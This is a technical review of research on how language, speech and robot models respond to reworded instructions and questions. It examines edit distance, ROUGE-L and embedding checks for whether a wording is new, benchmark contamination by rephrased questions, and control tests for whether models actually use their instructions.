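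Another test replaced the paragraph-length definitions the model had trained on with short prompts that averaged about 11 words and included no examples. The larger model scored 49.0% on classifying sentiment and 0% on judging how similar two sentences are. Gu and colleagues attribute these scores partly to the unfamiliar style of instruction. Many of the tasks were also of a new kind, so it is hard to say how much the style contributed.

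Sun and colleagues repeated their comparison with one worked example and reported that the model became slightly less sensitive to wording. Their results for the largest Flan-T5 don't clearly support this. On the 13 BIG-bench datasets tested both ways, the average loss from unseen wordings was 2.7 points without an example and 3.1 with one. The gap disappeared on MMLU, but it had been only half a point. Two examples may help more than one, and Gu's model was trained on a single wording per task, so it may have had more room to improve. Worked examples help in some settings, but the two studies together do not show that they reliably remove the effect of wording.

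### Reworded instructions in newer models

These early models had public training collections, so researchers could check which wordings each collection contained. They can rarely do this for the models people use today, because developers keep the training data private. Recent studies instead compare several wordings with the same meaning, without knowing which ones appeared in training. Some studies reword the instruction, which tells the model what to do with every input, while others reword only the individual question.

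Instructions can still matter a great deal when they set a strict requirement. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to answer simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words. The main results cover the 11 models that are not from Google:

| Wording of the requirement | Answers with the right length (%) |
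|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |

A second run of the plain wording gave 49.2%, so random variation can't explain the larger gaps. Human readers agreed on what the instructions required.

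The models did about as well with two of the negative wordings as with the plain one, so negative phrasing alone probably doesn't explain the errors. Zhan and colleagues also tried a positive sentence with the number last, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Nine models got the length right 36.7% of the time with this sentence, compared with 54.9% for the plain wording and 33.8% for the worst "avoid" wording. The number's position in the sentence may therefore matter about as much as whether the sentence is negative.

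The wording also changed which model ranked best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the 11 with the plain wording and fifth when the instruction was "Use no word count except N". About a quarter of model pairs swapped order between the two wordings. Counting words while writing is hard for a language model, and GPT-5.5 had its reasoning turned off, so this test probably shows more sensitivity than most everyday requests would. But newer models can still respond very differently to instructions that people read the same way.

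Small models can also get an answer right but its format wrong. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) used one prompt and three paraphrases of it to ask eight open models with about seven or eight billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON. For seven of the models, agreement on the category between the original prompt and a paraphrase was mostly above 90%. The format was far less stable in some of them. Llama 3 produced readable JSON 94.7% of the time with the original prompt and 14.8% with one paraphrase, while Mistral stayed between 96.0% and 97.5% throughout.

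Repeating the original prompt changed the results much less, so the paraphrases caused most of the failures. In one example, Qwen2.5 gave the correct category but left out the brackets around a list, making the reply invalid. The model would appear robust if only the category were scored, but a program that requires valid JSON would stop working. The eighth model, Olmo 3, was unstable in both respects and often gave different results even when the prompt stayed the same.

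Ordinary paraphrases of strict requirements do not always reduce compliance. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes a method for combining a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one. In one test, GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each of 200 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can check. The combined model followed the paraphrased instructions slightly more often than the originals. Zhan and colleagues designed some of their wordings to be awkward, whereas a language model asked for a paraphrase tends to produce clear, conventional wording. Both results can be right, and which is closer to everyday use depends on how people write.

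Rewording a prompt can improve results. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis that tested five models on 120 tasks, found that some kinds of change, such as altering the forms of words, gave significant gains in many models. The standard wording of a task may not be the best one for the model, so a study that compares it with only one or two alternatives may find a loss or a gain largely by chance.

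### Reworded questions

For multiple-choice benchmarks, researchers have mostly reworded the questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, keeping the options in their original order. Of the 34 models tested, 28 scored higher on the original MMLU questions than on typical mixtures of the versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. On average across the benchmarks, a model's answer changed between versions for 15 to 30% of questions. The ranking of the models barely changed.

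This resembles the gap between seen and unseen instructions, and the cause may be similar. The six benchmarks date from 2017 to 2020 and are easy to find online, so many models have probably trained on the original questions. Lunardi and colleagues found a trend toward a larger effect on the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks it was not statistically significant. They also noticed no change in the answers when they reworded the instruction above the questions, though they did not test this systematically.

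Newer and larger models often score almost as well on paraphrased questions as on the originals. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions from six benchmarks in three ways and recorded the drop in score from the original to the worst version. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, and none of the six open models lost more than 1.2. GPT-5 lost 5.7, but it was running with minimal reasoning. Typing errors and broken spacing lowered scores much more, by between 6.5 and 9.4 points across all eight models.

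Romanou and colleagues give two possible explanations for the small effect of paraphrases. The models may be robust to them, or a language model that rewrites a question may make it easier by using more standard language. If the second explanation is right, machine-written paraphrases understate the variety of what people type, which is a problem for most of this research. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to write the instructions, but this made their test much smaller.

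Automatic checks can remove difficult wordings too. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models would deal first with a living being or an object when both need attention. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of these questions, and two other models rejected 23 rewordings because their meaning might have changed. On the other 262, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first. This is good evidence about clear paraphrases, but like UniverSLU's test, it leaves out those that a reader might interpret differently.

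Rewording has a larger effect when it changes the steps needed to reach the answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on puzzles about who is in front of or behind whom. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by 11.2. The rewriting could turn "A is in front of B" into the equivalent "B is behind A", so a model that builds up the order in one direction must reverse some of the statements. This extra step, rather than unfamiliar wording, may explain part of the loss.

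*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) reports that larger models tend to be more consistent, but its selection of questions exaggerates the effect. The benchmark contains only questions for which Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered some versions reliably and others not, which was bound to make that model look worse. On general knowledge, the typical standard deviation of its accuracy across three versions of a question was 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The comparison between two Mistral models is fairer because neither was used to select the questions. The standard deviation was 0.16 for the smaller Mistral model and 0.11 for the larger. In mathematics, however, the smaller of two Qwen models was more consistent.

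Reasoning before answering does not always make a model more robust to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot in a video carries out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more robust to rewording but made those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model less robust. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive to rewording. These results may not carry over from scoring videos to answering text questions, but they are a reason to test reasoning models separately instead of assuming that they are more robust.

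### Why UniverSLU came out differently

UniverSLU's near-perfect scores on two of its three datasets account for some of the difference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found that higher scores also go with greater stability in text models. They rewrote 12,000 requests in ten ways each and had a language model grade the replies. Requests with higher average grades also had more stable ones, and the relationship explained 70% of the variation. But one bad reply both lowers a request's average and makes its grades less stable, so some of this relationship is automatic. Their rewrites also included typing errors, irrelevant text and deliberate vagueness. High scores can't explain why UniverSLU was also stable on emotion recognition, where it made many mistakes.

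UniverSLU was also trained on about 15 wordings per task, while the model in Gu's study was trained on only one. This variety could have taught UniverSLU to ignore small differences in phrasing. But Flan-T5 was trained on dozens of general instructions for question answering and still lost accuracy on the students' versions, so training on many wordings is not enough by itself.

A more convincing explanation is that UniverSLU had already been trained on the tasks. It had learned to recognise emotions from thousands of labelled clips, so the instruction only had to indicate which task to do. Sun and colleagues mostly tested tasks that were new to the model. The instruction for a new task has to explain what counts as a correct answer, so rewording it can reduce accuracy more. But training on a task does not fully protect a model from changes to the instruction. SALMONN had been trained on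 all seven of its tasks and still made many more errors when its transcription instruction was in capitals. The best test would reword the instructions for familiar and new tasks in the same model, with equally large changes to both.

The size of the change in wording may matter just as much. UniverSLU's new wordings were short phrases that usually shared a keyword with the old ones, while the students wrote whole instructions in their own style. The MMLU results also suggest that size matters, since the new wordings there were closest to the familiar ones in Flan-T5's internal representations and reduced accuracy the least. Arora and colleagues used edit distance to make sure that their wordings were new, so the strength of their evidence depends on whether edit distance captures the kind of difference that causes models to fail.

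## Edit distance as a test of whether a wording is new

Arora and colleagues checked that their test wordings were new by reading them and by requiring a large average edit distance from the training wordings. Their paper lists the trial model's seen and unseen wordings, so anyone can repeat the calculation. For those wordings, the average distance is a weak test, because even an exact copy of a training wording could pass.

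### How to count edits

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the usual form of edit distance in 1965, in work on error-correcting codes, and many papers call it Levenshtein distance. It can compare texts letter by letter or word by word. Speech researchers routinely use the word version to calculate word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as substitutions, deletions and insertions.

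The calculation starts from the beginnings of the two sequences and works forwards. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ items of sequence $a$ and the first $j$ items of sequence $b$. Reducing $i$ items to nothing takes $i$ deletions, and building $j$ items from nothing takes $j$ insertions, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Every other value follows from three that are already known:

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete } a_i\text{)} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert } b_j\text{)} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or substitute)} \end{cases}$$

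The bracket is 1 if the two items differ and 0 if they are the same.

One of UniverSLU's unseen wordings for emotion recognition is "Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance", and one of its training wordings is "Understanding the emotional content of spoken utterance". For the first few words of each, the values are:

| | (nothing) | Understanding | the | emotional | content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
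| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Detecting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| emotional | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| content | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The 2 in the bottom right corner means that two edits are enough so far, replacing "Detecting" with "Understanding" and inserting "the". Changing "in" to "of" is a third edit, and the last two words already match, so the distance is 3.

### The 0.9 rule on real phrases

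Three edits are a lot for a phrase of four words and very few for a page, so researchers usually divide by a length. For an unseen wording $u$ and training wordings $t_1, \dots, t_k$, Arora and colleagues' score is

$$s(u) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{D(u, t_i)}{|u|},$$

where $|u|$ is the length of the unseen wording. They required it to exceed 0.9 for all three datasets.

The paper doesn't specify whether its edit distance counts words or characters. Counting words fits the published phrases. Ignoring capitals, the five unseen wordings then have an average distance of 0.92 for spoken commands and about 1.1 for both emotions and intents, so all three datasets pass. This doesn't rule out characters, but the figures below count words unless noted otherwise.

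"Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance" has six words and needs 88 edits in total to reach the 15 training wordings for emotion, one after another. Its score is 88/15/6 = 0.98, a comfortable pass. Yet the training wording in the example above is only three edits away, which is 3/6 = 0.5 by the same measure. The other unseen emotion wordings vary a great deal:

| Unseen wording for emotion recognition | Words | Average score | Edits to the nearest training wording | Score for the nearest |
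|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance | 6 | 0.978 | 3 | 0.500 |
| Identifying emotions conveyed through speech | 5 | 1.427 | 5 | 1.000 |
| Perceive the emotion conveyed through speech | 6 | 1.167 | 6 | 1.000 |
| Discern the feelings embedded in spoken utterance | 7 | 0.857 | 4 | 0.571 |
| Categorize the emotional content of verbal expression | 7 | 0.905 | 3 | 0.429 |

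The last wording just passes on its average, although it shares "the emotional content of" with a training wording and differs from it in only three words. The one about "feelings" has the lowest average of the five and would fail if judged alone, even though it is the only one that avoids the keyword "emotion" and is in that respect the newest. Two of the unseen command wordings, "Understanding spoken instructions" and "Identify spoken instructions", would also fail, at 0.89. If Arora and colleagues did count words, they must have applied the threshold to each dataset's average, not to each wording.

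The main weakness is averaging over the training wordings, because one close match among 15 hardly changes the mean. "Decoding oral requests" is a training wording for spoken commands, and it shares no words with the other 14, which are also three words long. Scored against the full training list, itself included, it gets 14 × 3/15/3 = 0.93. A verbatim copy would therefore pass, with a higher score than two phrases that really are new. Arora and colleagues also read the wordings through, and would presumably have noticed a copy that the score missed.

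### Dividing by length

A difference in length can also raise the score, regardless of word choice. Turning a short phrase into a longer one takes at least one insertion for each extra word. The 15 training wordings for emotion average 7.7 words, while "Identifying emotions conveyed through speech" has five. Length alone contributes 0.55 to its score of 1.43. Longer training wordings would raise the score further without making the test phrase any newer.

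Even the nearest distance is misleading here. One training wording is "Extracting and identifying the emotions conveyed through spoken utterances". It contains four of the five words in the unseen phrase, in the same order, and a reader would probably call the unseen phrase a shortened version of it. But turning the unseen phrase into this wording takes five edits, so the score is 5/5 = 1.0, the same as for a five-word phrase with no words in common.

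Length affects the score enough that a wording can be closer to another task's wordings than to those of its own task. The training wordings for spoken commands all have three words, so few of the edits to them come from extra length. "Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance" needs 86 edits in total to reach the 15 command wordings, which gives 86/15/6 = 0.96, slightly closer than its score of 0.98 against the emotion wordings. The two emotion wordings that end in "speech" are also closer to the command wordings than to the other emotion wordings.

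A common alternative is to divide by the length of the longer string, as in the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), the manual for a similarity search library. This keeps the result between 0 and 1. The same phrase then has an average distance of 0.75 from its own task and still 0.96 from spoken commands, which puts the tasks in a sensible order. The phrase would also have failed a threshold of 0.9.

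Neither version behaves quite like an ordinary distance. Dividing by the unseen wording's length gives a result that depends on which phrase is the unseen one. Dividing by the longer length is symmetric, but it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Going from "ab" to "ba" takes two edits and scores 2/2, or 1. Going from "ab" to "aba" takes one edit, as does going from "aba" to "ba", and each step scores 1/3, so the detour scores only 2/3. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) shows that this can be fixed by dividing the number of edits by the number of steps in the whole conversion, including steps that leave an item unchanged. "Delete a, keep b, add a" then has two edits in three steps, so the direct route also scores 2/3. For a comparison of a few dozen short phrases,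 this matters much less than the effect of length.

### Words or characters

Counting edits in characters instead of words can change whether a wording counts as new. The unseen command wording "Decode vocal orders" differs from "Decoding oral requests" in all three words, so its word-level score is 3/3 = 1.0. Counted in characters, the difference is 11 edits, and "Decode vocal orders" is 19 characters long, so the score is 11/19 = 0.58. The character-level score is lower partly because "Decode" and "Decoding", which are forms of one word, share most of their letters. But letters that match by accident, such as the "o", "a" and "l" in "vocal" and "oral", also lower it.

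A threshold of 0.9 is stricter when edit distance is measured in characters than in words. An appendix to *Assessing evaluation procedures for individual researchers* (2015), which used edit distance to compare documents, reports that a passage from the United States Declaration of Independence and an equally long one from Dante's *Divine Comedy* are less than 0.8 apart by characters, while two random strings of characters are about 0.9 apart. By words, two unrelated sentences of equal length can easily reach 1.0. Readers therefore cannot judge a normalised edit distance unless the paper states its unit.

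### New wording and changed meaning

A paraphrase has to differ in form and agree in meaning, and edit distance measures only the first. Sometimes the two pull in opposite directions. The speech-detection wordings that Arora and colleagues rejected for their meaning are an example. Take the accepted wording "Identify if there is speech in the provided audio" as a reference:

| Wording | Decision | Edits from the reference | Divided by its own length |
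|---|---|---|---|
| Determine the presence of spoken words in the audio | accepted | 7 | 0.78 |
| Appraise if there are audible utterances in the audio | rejected | 5 | 0.56 |
| Assess if there is language spoken in the audio | rejected | 4 | 0.44 |

The accepted paraphrase has the largest edit distance from the original. A low distance would not have made the rejected wordings acceptable, and a rule that favors high distance would choose the accepted one without checking whether it keeps the original meaning. If researchers ask a language model for rewordings and keep only the distant ones, they may well get more changes in meaning, because the easiest way to increase the distance from a sentence is to change what it means.

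*How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?* (2022) adds variants of existing instructions to the training data and plots how much they differ from the originals word by word. In one extreme case, a section on things to avoid becomes "Matters to shirk", followed by a warning not to introduce "any novo word". Another variant asks for "a accurate responded to the yielded matter". These variants count as very different from the originals, but a person would struggle to follow them, so a model's failure on one shouldn't be counted as a failure on a paraphrase.

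Good paraphrases can also share no words. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, give the pair "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you have to do". The word-level distance between these two is as large as between two unrelated commands of the same lengths.

### Comparing with the nearest wording

An obvious fix is to compare each new wording with the most similar existing one instead of with the average. Methods that generate instructions automatically already do this. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a language model writes new instructions based on a small set written by people. To keep the collection varied, the method adds an instruction only if its similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023) adopted this rule, and *SeRL* (2025), which has a model write its own training problems, uses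 the same cutoff.

The similarity measure in these papers is ROUGE-L. It looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual version of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

ROUGE-L is a form of edit distance that allows only insertions and deletions, so changing a word takes one of each. The smallest number of edits between two texts is then $m+n-2L$, and ROUGE-L is $1-(m+n-2L)/(m+n)$. The "Detecting" and "Understanding" wordings from the worked example share four words in order, "emotional content spoken utterance", so their similarity is 8/13 = 0.62.

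That is below 0.7, so *Self-Instruct*'s rule would also have accepted this wording. It would have accepted all five unseen emotion wordings. "Identifying emotions conveyed through speech" scores 8/14 = 0.57 against the longer training wording that nearly contains it. Unlike Arora and colleagues' score, this measure does rank the pair among the closest. Checking the nearest wording rules out verbatim copies, but the cutoff still has to suit the length of the texts and the purpose. The 0.7 rule is meant to limit repetition in a training set. Showing that a test wording is really new requires a stricter cutoff, and 0.5 would have rejected three of the five.

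*Self-Instruct* also reports how close its starting instructions were to those in its tests, again using the nearest match for each. The average was 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for a set of instructions modelled on what users ask. Only one instruction was identical, "answer the following question", and the questions that followed it were quite different, so identical wording doesn't necessarily mean a repeated task.

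A similar false alarm is likely if the comparison includes the option list. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives two different algebra questions that a string-matching check wrongly matches because both end with the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". UniverSLU's prompts for one dataset always contain the same commands or emotions. Counting these in the edit distance would make any two wordings look alike, so the comparison should cover only the instruction.

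### Rephrased text that string matching misses

Most evidence about how well these checks work comes from developers testing whether benchmark questions also occur in a model's training data, since a model that has seen the questions may get an inflated score. These developers need to find near copies, whereas Arora and colleagues needed to show that there were none. In both cases, if a check misses rephrased copies, finding no match is only weak evidence that there are none.

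The traditional check is n-gram overlap, which looks for a run of consecutive words or characters that occurs in both texts. Yang and colleagues report that developers counted 13 shared words in a row as a copy for GPT-3 and 50 shared characters for GPT-4. The method is fast enough for huge training sets, but it would be useless on UniverSLU's instructions. The unseen wordings are three to seven words long, so even an exact copy could not contain a run of 13 words.

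Rephrasing test questions did almost nothing to stop Llama 2 from benefiting from training on them. Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions in MMLU, then trained Llama 2 on the rephrased versions. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original test rose from 54.8% to 85.9% when they rephrased both questions and options. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

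They then tested whether various methods could tell rephrased pairs of MMLU questions from random pairs, using 100 of each. The figures are F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Exact copies (three subjects) | Rephrased in English (three subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consecutive words in common | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0 |
| Embeddings, first model | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Embeddings, second model | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.11 to 0.99 |
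| Embeddings followed by a language model's judgement | 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

The score of zero means that string matching caught none of the rephrased questions. This is partly because Yang and colleagues' rephrasing procedure runs a detector such as n-gram overlap on each new version and tries again if the detector finds a match. The surviving versions were therefore bound to be hard for that detector.

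Rephrased copies also appear when nobody is trying to hide them. The MATH benchmark's test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes the same question, worded as how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Changing one nine-word question into the other takes five word edits, and their ROUGE-L is 0.56, so *Self-Instruct*'s rule would count them as different. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by a language model, Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 12.8% of the problems in a standard coding test.

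In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the much larger training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for items that teach a model to solve a test problem, even if the text is quite different. They then applied developers' screens, including those for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to these duplicates. No single screen removed more than 6.5% of them. All the screens together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for one set of programming problems and 0.6% for another. Their definition of a duplicate is broad and includes training problems that are more general than the test problem, so string matching would do better on plain paraphrases than these rates suggest. But the results confirm that a large distance between two texts is weak evidence about whether one prepares a model for the other.

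*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool for very large text collections that can match a ten-token span even if some of the words differ. It lists 36 benchmark questions that the tool flagged and exact search did not, each checked manually. This kind of search catches more word swaps than exact search, but it would probably still miss a completely restructured sentence.

### Measuring meaning with embeddings

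The usual alternative to edit distance is to compare embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike edit distance, this measure can detect that "feelings" and "emotions" are close in meaning.

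Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited all subjects. At 0.8, the method could pick out rephrased questions in abstract algebra but missed many in sociology. At 0.4, it wrongly flagged many different algebra questions because they all resembled one another. Wordings for a single task are even harder to tell apart, since they are all meant to be about the same thing.

A high similarity doesn't guarantee a duplicate either. Among the most similar pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled, 60 to 85% of those with a cosine above 0.8 were true duplicates. Both teams therefore use embeddings only to collect candidates, and then use a language model to judge each pair. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked their model's judgements by hand, it had recognised at least 96% of the exact and equivalent duplicates but missed 30% of the pairs they had labelled as "subsets" in one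 set of programming problems.

For paraphrase tests, researchers can use the method in reverse, taking high similarity to confirm that the meaning has stayed the same. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for instructions to robots in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They had a language model write candidate paraphrases and kept only those whose embeddings were close enough to that of the original instruction and that a second language model judged equivalent to it. From these, they picked wordings that were as far from one another as possible.

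One of the researchers later read all 240 paraphrases used in the experiments and checked whether a robot that did exactly what the original instruction asked would also have done exactly what the paraphrase asked. By this standard, 78 of the 240 (32%) had changed the task, a high failure rate for paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks. However, the only reader knew the study's hypotheses and the standard is strict, so another reader might have objected to fewer.

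On a set of tasks where the robot can tell what to do only from the instruction, paraphrasing lowered one model's success rate by 31.8 points when the paraphrase kept the instruction's meaning and by 55.8 points when it didn't. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording was therefore a correct response to a different request. The model had a serious problem with real paraphrases, but without the manual check the problem would have looked even larger.

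### Distance and difficulty

Evidence is mixed on whether distant wordings are harder for models than close ones. The clearest counterexample comes from robot models. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 4,092 paraphrases of simple instructions such as "Turn on the stove". "Turn on the hob" is one word edit away, or 0.25 of the paraphrase's length. "Go to the stove and turn it on" is six edits away, or 0.75. Changing the name of the object lowered success far more than changing the rest of the sentence. One model succeeded on 90.0% of paraphrases that kept the original noun, including indirect ones phrased as questions or hints, and on 41.7% of those that replaced it.

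Kim and colleagues designed a distance specifically for such instructions. It combines two similarities. The keyword similarity $S_K$ matches each content word of the original to the closest word in the paraphrase, using embeddings, and averages the results. The structural similarity $S_T$ compares grammatical structure. A program draws each sentence as a tree that shows which words depend on which, and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The paraphrase distance is

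$$PD = 1 - \bigl(\alpha S_K + (1-\alpha) S_T\bigr),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ unless stated otherwise. This captures much more than a count of words. But replacing only the noun gives an average distance of 0.11 or 0.12, and keeping the noun while splitting the action in two, as in "Go to the stove and turn it on", gives 0.21. The distance ranks the kind of change that causes most failures as the smaller one.

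Other models are sensitive to different changes in wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, models that score robot videos were usually more sensitive to restructured sentences, or to descriptions from another perspective, than to replaced words. A difficulty scale based on one kind of model may therefore be wrong for another, even within robotics.

Closeness to training text is no better at predicting which prompts will work. Wahle and colleagues searched a web corpus of 350 billion tokens for the text nearest to each of their prompts, and measured the similarity with ROUGE-L. Most of the paraphrased prompts that led to high scores were no closer to the corpus text than the original prompts were. The researchers did not have the models' real training data and used the corpus in its place, so the result is only suggestive. Distances inside the model might predict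 success better, since they reflect which wordings the model processes similarly, but the trend that Sun and colleagues found across individual wordings was weak.

### What a screen can certify

Researchers can show that the training list contains no near copy of a test wording by comparing the wording with its nearest neighbour in the list, stating the unit of distance and allowing for differences in length. This check is useful and takes little effort for a few hundred short phrases. It doesn't show that the wording is new to the model, because the list covers only the instruction tuning. Developers first train most models on huge amounts of text, in which a phrase such as "Identify spoken instructions" could have occurred many times.

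Human readers need to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same, preferably several who don't know what result the researchers hope for. The difficulty of a wording can only be measured from the model's own results, reported for each wording. UniverSLU's emotion test would have been a good place to compare wordings, but UniverSLU reports only an average. "Categorize the emotional content of verbal expression" is three words away from a training wording, while "Discern the feelings embedded in spoken utterance" avoids the usual keyword. Equal accuracy on both would be much stronger evidence of robustness than any edit distance.

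## Robustness to wording and disregard for the instruction

Rewording an instruction should leave a model's behaviour unchanged, and the simplest way to achieve this is to ignore the instruction. A model that does so passes every paraphrase test, however much the wording changes. Li and colleagues point out in their study of paraphrased robot instructions that paraphrasing can't distinguish such a model from a robust one. Stable accuracy is evidence of understanding only if the model also behaves differently when given an instruction for a different task.

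### Other clues to the task

Training rewards a model for using the wording only if the wording adds information. Let $x$ be the recording, $o$ the option list, $u$ the wording and $y$ the correct answer. If $x$ and $o$ already determine the task, then

$$p(y \mid x, o, u) = p(y \mid x, o),$$

and a model can reach the lowest possible loss without using $u$ at all. At least three things besides the wording can indicate the task:

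- The option list. A list of "neutral", "happy", "sad" and "angry" shows that the question is about emotion, whatever the sentence before it asks for.
- The kind of input. A clip of one spoken word suits keyword recognition, while a full sentence about the lights suits a home assistant.
- The recording style of a dataset. Each dataset has its own speakers, rooms and microphones. If every clip with a certain background sound came with an emotion question in training, that sound is enough to identify the task.

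The trial version of UniverSLU could have used all of these clues. Its three datasets differ in both option lists and recordings, and training without option lists removed only the first clue. A test with a wrong or empty instruction could have shown whether the model needed the wording, but Arora and colleagues don't report one.

They report a "following rate" of 100%, which means only that every answer was one of the listed options. A model would also score 100% if it used the list but ignored the sentence before it.

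The full model provides slightly better evidence. The 17-dataset version uses SLURP's recordings for two tasks, so the model can't tell from a recording alone which task the user wants. It managed both, with 86.3% accuracy on intents and an F1 score of 74.8 (out of 100) on names and dates, so it must have used something in the prompt to distinguish them. However, only the intent prompt includes an option list, and the model could have relied on whether a list was present.

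A better test would use one recording and one list of options that mixes the answers to two tasks, such as "female", "angry", "male" and "sad". The model could then tell only from the wording whether the question is about gender or emotion. UniverSLU may well pass such a test, but the published results don't show whether it would.

### Control instructions

Researchers can check whether a model uses its instruction by changing what the instruction asks for or by removing its content. In the first four tests below, a model that ignores the instruction performs as well as it did before the change. In the last test, such a model gives the same output for both tasks and so fails at least one.

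| Control | Expected result if the model uses the instruction | Difficulty in interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Another task's instruction | It stops doing the original task and does the other one if it can | The wrong instruction may mislead a model that could have managed without any |
| Negated instruction | It avoids its usual answer | There is often no single correct response, and a wrong answer may be obedience |
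| Empty instruction | Accuracy falls, unless the input makes the task obvious | The model may fail because the prompt looks unfamiliar |
| Nonsense | The same as for an empty instruction | The odd text may itself disturb the model |
| Two valid tasks for one input | It does whichever task the instruction asks for | The data need correct answers for both tasks |

If a model's score stays the same when the instruction is empty or nonsense, that is strong evidence that the model didn't need the instruction. A lower score is harder to interpret, as SALMONN's zeros without an instruction showed. Wrong instructions can also give mixed results, as they did for Flan-T5, which used its instruction but didn't depend much on the exact meaning.

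Li and colleagues chose wrong instructions for their robot tests. They gave a model the instruction for another task but still scored it on the original one. The wrong instruction was fluent and familiar from training, so a drop in success couldn't be due to strange text. If $c$ is the success rate with the correct instruction and $w$ the rate with the wrong one, they define the "language share" as

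$$L = \frac{c - w}{c}.$$

The language share $L$ is an upper limit on how much of the model's success depends on the instruction, because a wrong instruction can also mislead the model. If a paraphrase does no worse than a wrong instruction, it can lower success by at most $c - w$, or $Lc$. A model with a success rate of 98% and a language share of 2% can then lose only about two points, so its stability under paraphrase is almost no evidence of how well it understands language.

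### Robots that keep doing the same thing

The clearest cases of disregard for the instruction come from vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Developers often fine-tune a model on a single wording per task and test it on the same wording.

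In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx", and the robot moved almost exactly as before. Given the correct instruction, it still reached for the usual spot when the dressing was gone, and it grasped a can of alphabet soup when one had replaced the dressing. This is evidence of a memorised movement, but Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with only one task and don't give a success rate for nonsense instructions.

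Zhou and colleagues also ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task with paraphrased instructions and, separately, with altered tasks. On the Goal suite, the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* reports success rates of 98%, 93% and 97% with paraphrases, close to the 98%, 92% and 97% with the original instructions. All three models scored zero when the task itself changed. Zhou and colleagues describe the stability under paraphrasing as "illusory robustness".

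That description doesn't fit the Goal suite well, because all ten of its tasks take place in the same scene and a model that ignored the instruction couldn't choose the right task 98% of the time. The zeros show that the models can't perform altered tasks, perhaps because they never learned the movements, which is different from ignoring the instruction.

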